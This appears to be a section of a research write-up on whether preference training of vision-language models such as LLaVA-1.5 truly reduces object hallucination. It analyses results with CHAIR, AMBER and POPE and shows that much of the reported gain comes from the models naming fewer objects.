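A model can lower its hallucination rate without recognising objects any better. In the photograph of the table, it might leave out the fork because it has recognised that there isn't one. But it might also end its description before it gets to the cutlery, or write just as much but describe the lighting and the arrangement of the food instead of naming more objects. Both of these alternatives tend to reduce object recall, so recall helps to distinguish them from better recognition.

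### Comparing models at equal object recall

Lee measured how much of a trained model's improvement the untrained model can match just by stopping earlier. At every step, a language model can choose a special token that ends the text. Adding a constant $b$ to this token's raw score makes the model stop sooner. For example, if the most likely next word has a probability of 0.6 and the end token has a probability of 0.05, $b = 2.5$ is enough to end the caption there.

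Lee used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. A positive bias can therefore only cut the original caption short, so one set of captions from the untrained model is enough to calculate its hallucination rate and recall for every positive bias.

Let $H$ be the hallucination rate ($\text{CHAIR}_i$) and $R$ the object recall, with $\pi_0$ for the untrained model and $\pi$ for the trained one. $S_0(r)$ is the untrained model's hallucination rate when the bias brings its recall down to $r$. Then

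$$\Delta_{\text{raw}} = H(\pi_0) - H(\pi), \qquad \Delta_S = S_0(R(\pi)) - H(\pi), \qquad s = 1 - \frac{\Delta_S}{\Delta_{\text{raw}}}$$

$\Delta_{\text{raw}}$ is the usual improvement, $\Delta_S$ is what remains of it at equal recall, and $s$ is the share that stopping reproduces.

The test covers four public checkpoints trained from LLaVA-1.5-7B. RLAIF-V learned from AI feedback, CHAIR-DPO from a reward based on CHAIR, CSR from scores it gave its own responses with help from CLIP, and HA-DPO from rejected responses with inserted hallucinations. For CHAIR-DPO, training lowered $\text{CHAIR}_i$ from 14.39 to 3.90 percent, a raw gain of 10.49 points, but recall also fell from 80.5 to 65.1 percent. When the untrained model stopped early enough to match that recall, its $\text{CHAIR}_i$ was about 6.3 percent. The gain at equal recall is therefore 2.39 points, which means that $1 - 2.39/10.49$,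 or 77 percent, of the raw gain disappears when recall is matched.

| Checkpoint | $\text{CHAIR}_i$ (%) | Object recall (%) | Raw gain | Gain at equal recall (95% interval) | Share from stopping (%) | Share on 500 other photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 14.39 | 80.5 | | | | |
| RLAIF-V | 3.39 | 68.4 | 10.99 | 4.25 (2.62 to 6.07) | 61 | 58 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.90 | 65.1 | 10.49 | 2.39 (0.97 to 4.13) | 77 | 61 |
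| CSR | 5.49 | 66.0 | 8.90 | 1.28 (−0.03 to 2.75) | 86 | 74 |
| HA-DPO | 12.07 | 76.2 | 2.32 | −1.49 (−4.40 to 1.30) | unstable | unstable |

Stopping reproduced 58 to 86 percent of the gain for the first three checkpoints. HA-DPO's raw gain was too small for its share to be meaningful. On the second set of photographs, the remaining gains of the first three were 5.0, 4.6 and 2.5 points, all clearly above zero. On AMBER, stopping reproduced 20, 64 and 103 percent of their gains. RLAIF-V's share was low there because its Cover score fell by only 1.8 points.

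Comparing captions of equal length would have hidden most of this. When Lee set the bias to match word count instead of recall, stopping reproduced only 0 to 22 percent of the three checkpoints' gains. RLAIF-V's captions are slightly longer than the untrained model's, at 93 words against 90, but name 2.2 object categories instead of 3.2.

Cutting captions short is also a crude baseline. When Lee asked the untrained model to describe each image "briefly", its $\text{CHAIR}_i$ was 11.5 percent at a recall of 79.0, compared with 13.2 percent when captions were cut short to reach the same recall. That difference could be due to chance, but on AMBER the brief prompt did significantly better than cutting captions short. Changing the prompt might therefore provide some of the gain from training that remains at equal recall.

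### Caution about naming objects

The trained models don't simply stop earlier, since their captions are 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as the shortened captions with the same recall. Stopping early imitates them well partly because they are much more likely to omit objects that come late in the untrained captions. Lee listed the objects in each untrained caption in order of first mention. RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR omitted 3 to 7 percent of the real objects in the first third of the list and 36 to 51 percent in the last third. Hallucinated objects also tend to come late in a caption, so cutting off the end removes many real and hallucinated objects.

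Making the trained models write longer captions brought back few of the missing objects, which suggests that stopping early was not the main cause of the loss. Lee lengthened the captions by giving the end token a negative bias of up to 10. The three models recovered only 2 to 9 percent of the recall they had lost on COCO, and 94 to 96 percent of the added object mentions repeated a category already in the caption. For instance, RLAIF-V added a closing sentence about a bride and groom with their cake to a caption that already mentioned the people and the cake.

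The untrained model's captions named almost half of the real objects that the three trained models missed, which suggests that training made the models more cautious about naming objects. But this caution often prevented errors. Only 39 to 42 percent of the objects that the untrained model named and a trained one did not were in the photograph, compared with 73 percent of all the objects in the untrained captions.

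Lee also tried adding the missing objects back. A program compares the two models' captions and finds objects that only the untrained model named. It adds a sentence such as "There is also a cup in the image" if the untrained model gave the word's first token a high enough probability when it first wrote the word. For RLAIF-V, the threshold is about 28 percent.

Lee chose the thresholds on one set of photographs so that recall would return to the untrained model's level, then tested them on the other set. The hallucination rates below count each object once per caption. The last column compares the result with the untrained model stopped at the same recall, and a positive number means restoration did better.

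| Model | Recall after restoration (%) | Hallucination rate after restoration (%) | Advantage at equal recall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 80.1 | 26.9 | |
| RLAIF-V | 79.2 | 21.6 | 3.10 (0.31 to 5.21) |
| CHAIR-DPO | 79.5 | 25.0 | 0.18 (−1.68 to 1.58) |
| CSR | 79.7 | 25.8 | −0.28 (−2.38 to 1.10) |

Once recall is fully restored, only RLAIF-V keeps a clear advantage. CHAIR-DPO's hallucination rate was 7.6 percent before this, so restoring its recall erased nearly all of its gain. More than half of the added objects were hallucinations. With a stricter threshold that restored only half of the lost recall, CHAIR-DPO kept a clear advantage of 4.4 points. This suggests that CHAIR-DPO improves the trade-off between hallucination and recall, but that the improvement does not hold at the original recall.

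### Whether the models' caution depends on the image

A model can become cautious about forks in general, or only about forks that aren't in the picture. To distinguish these, Lee took the untrained model's 500 captions and measured how training had changed the log-probability of each object word. Let $\bar d_{\text{real}}$ be the average change for objects in the photograph and $\bar d_{\text{false}}$ the average change for hallucinated ones. Lee calculated the difference between them with the correct photograph $m$ and again with an unrelated one, $m'$:

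$$D = \big[\bar d_{\text{real}} - \bar d_{\text{false}}\big]_{m} - \big[\bar d_{\text{real}} - \bar d_{\text{false}}\big]_{m'}$$

A positive $D$ means the image helps the model separate real objects from false ones better than it did before training. RLAIF-V had a $D$ of 3.36. With the correct photograph, training made false objects about 1,000 times less likely on average, but it also made real ones about 15 times less likely. The model had therefore become both less likely to name objects and better at using the image.

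CHAIR-DPO's $D$ was 0.00. It lowered the probability of false objects more than that of real ones, but the difference was just as large with the wrong photograph. It may have learned which objects are often hallucinated, or relied on the preceding words of the caption, which stayed the same. $D$ was slightly negative for CSR and HA-DPO.

The models' answers to POPE's yes/no questions also changed mostly because the models became more cautious overall. On the random split, RLAIF-V answered "yes" to 33.5 percent of the questions, down from 40.6, and its accuracy fell from 88.4 to 82.8 percent. Lee shifted the untrained model's preference between "yes" and "no" until it answered "yes" as often as each trained model. Its accuracy was then within 0.8 points of the trained model's for all four checkpoints on every split.

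### Object recall after an image comparison

All four checkpoints learned from pairs of responses, so these results don't settle the matter for models trained with an image-comparison loss. The best available evidence on those models is AMBER's Cover score, which Wang and colleagues reported for MDPO and Fu and colleagues for CHiP:

| Model | Training | Cover (%) | Hal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-v1.0-3B | none | 75.6 | 64.9 |
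| | DPO | 74.1 | 58.9 |
| | MDPO | 67.4 | 37.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 51.8 | 34.7 |
| | DPO | 55.1 | 34.5 |
| | MDPO | 52.4 | 24.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | none | 61.0 | 48.6 |
| | DPO | 61.0 | 38.9 |
| | CHiP | 57.8 | 24.5 |
| Muffin-13B | none | 48.3 | 32.1 |
| | DPO | 46.9 | 26.5 |
| | CHiP | 45.3 | 17.6 |

Cover is lower with the image comparison than with DPO in all four models. Wang and colleagues call the decrease "minor", but after MDPO Bunny's Cover was 8.2 points, or about a ninth, below its untrained level. CHiP also changes the response comparison, so its drop in Cover may have another cause. In Kim and Yoon's experiments, which isolate the image comparison better, adding crops to DPO lowered Cover by 1.4 and 1.7 points while Hal fell by about four.

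For LLaVA-1.5-7B, MDPO's Cover is slightly above the untrained model's, so earlier stopping can't explain its improvement on that model. Earlier stopping might explain part of MDPO's lead over DPO, because MDPO's CHAIR score on AMBER is 2.1 points lower than DPO's and its Cover is 2.7 points lower. In Lee's test, stopping earlier lowered the untrained model's CHAIR score by 0.9 points when it lowered Cover by 1.8, and by 2.8 points when it lowered Cover by 5.2. At that rate, losing 2.7 points of Cover would lower the CHAIR score by about 1.4 points, two thirds of MDPO's lead. This estimate is rough because the DPO model may respond differently to stopping.

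Evidence from a newer model also gives MDPO's captions little advantage. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with several methods, using preference data from the model's own responses. They scored captions with the harmonic mean of accuracy and coverage, where $H$ is the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated and $C$ is Cover:

$$\text{Caption Score} = \frac{2\,(1-H)\,C}{(1-H)+C}$$

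| Training | AMBER Caption Score | COCO Caption Score | AMBER yes/no accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.5 | 73.2 | 83.9 |
| DPO | 77.7 | 74.8 | 71.8 |
| MDPO | 76.3 | 74.2 | 82.9 |
| SymMPO | 75.5 | 74.2 | 85.4 |

DPO had the best caption scores of these methods and by far the worst accuracy on yes/no questions, much as in Liu and colleagues' experiments with LLaVA-1.5. The AMBER caption score depends mostly on coverage here, because the untrained model, with an $H$ of 4.9 percent and a Cover of 64.0, would have scored only 78.0 even with every hallucination removed. If MDPO did not increase $H$, its score of 76.3 implies a Cover between 61.7 and 63.7, slightly below the untrained model's.

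MDPO's gain on questions with a false premise is better evidence of grounding, but still ambiguous. Bunny averaged 1.50 out of six on them after DPO and 4.17 after MDPO, but a model that denied the presence of every object it was asked about would also score well. Bunny's counting score also rose, from 2.50 to 3.50, which a general tendency to deny objects wouldn't explain, but each of these averages covers only twelve questions.

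### Gains on tasks that need the image

Broader visual tests can help show whether a model sees better, because a model can't improve at comparing two similar photographs by naming fewer objects. Wu and colleagues measured each benchmark's "visual dependency", the percentage by which the untrained LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B's score fell when they removed the images. The drop was only about 4 percent on ScienceQA but large on LLaVA-Bench, MM-Vet and MMHal-Bench.

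The gains from S-VCO, a symmetric loss, grew with how much a benchmark depends on the image, and they grew more steeply than those of any other method tested. Its score on ScienceQA fell slightly. One would expect this pattern if the loss teaches a model to use images. DPO and MDPO showed weaker upward trends, while supervised fine-tuning made the model worse on the benchmarks that depend more on the image.

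However, the trend is based on only nine measures. The three most dependent benchmarks use a language model to grade free answers, so a change in answering style could produce some of the trend. Much of the gain on LLaVA-Bench didn't need an image comparison. The untrained model scored 74.5, and training on the same MVC data raised this to 83.5 with DPO and 85.0 with S-VCO.

Multiple-choice scores depend less on a model's writing style. S-VCO scored 73.0 percent on MMVP and 71.0 percent on CV-Bench, compared with 71.3 and 68.8 percent for DPO on the same data. These differences are small, but caution about naming objects doesn't explain them. Wu and colleagues did not report object recall, so S-VCO could have improved visual perception and still made descriptions less complete.

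### The trade between hallucination and detail

Models also often mention fewer real objects when a method reduces hallucination without changing their weights. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) tested six such methods on LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP. Some contrast predictions under different inputs, as visual contrastive decoding does, and others adjust the model's attention or internal representations. Hallucination rates correlated positively with the share of real objects mentioned, at 0.73 for $\text{CHAIR}_s$ and object recall and 0.70 for AMBER's Hal and Cover.

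The plots that accompany these correlations show LLaVA-NeXT under seven settings. If the correlations use only those seven points, they could be due to chance. Two methods were also exceptions on CHAIR, lowering hallucination while preserving recall. Visual contrastive decoding produced fuller descriptions with more hallucinations.

Fazli and colleagues also used MMStar, a test of perception and reasoning built from questions that require the image. Only two of the 18 combinations of model and method improved fine-grained perception by more than one point, and most made it worse. Fazli and colleagues did not test trained models, but Lee did, and none of the four trained checkpoints differed significantly from the untrained model on MMStar's overall score.

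Preference training that gives more weight to serious errors also reduced coverage. Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on response pairs with severity labels for the errors in the rejected response. Their loss asks for a larger gap when the errors are worse:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta - \lambda \bar S]\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, and $\bar S$ is the severity on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, even the most severe error strengthens the first training step by only 2.5 percent, so the loss is almost the same as ordinary DPO.

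Its results were also close to DPO's. Across the four trained versions, AMBER Hal fell from 35.9 to between 25.1 and 26.9 percent, and Cover fell from 51.7 to between 49.6 and 50.4. On POPE's adversarial split, precision rose slightly, recall fell by about a point, and F1 ended 0.3 points below the untrained model's. Alqahtani and colleagues note that one can't tell from these totals why coverage fell.

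For the version trained with plain DPO, AMBER's CHAIR score fell by 2.5 points and Cover fell by 1.8. In Lee's test, stopping at the same drop in Cover lowered the CHAIR score by 0.9 points, so stopping might account for about a third of the 2.5-point improvement.

A reward for naming real objects can avoid the loss of coverage. Long and colleagues had a model label whether each of 160 kinds of object was present in 5,000 COCO photographs, and people checked samples of the labels. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning on its own descriptions. When they used GRPO, which gives every word in a response the same credit, the caption score on AMBER fell from 76.5 to 69.9. In a separate test of detailed descriptions, the number of facts per response fell from 41.6 to 31.7.

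The paper's own method, SCAPO, scores each part of a sentence separately. A part with any hallucinated object gets a penalty, a part with no objects gets a small penalty, and a part with only real objects earns a reward, mostly for objects not yet mentioned. This raised AMBER Cover from 64.0 to 73.2 percent, while the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated barely changed, from 4.9 to 4.8 percent. With rewards only for objects in COCO's own labels, Cover rose to just 66.1 percent. Much of the lost detail may therefore come from what the training rewards, since the model could evidently name many more objects correctly than it did before.
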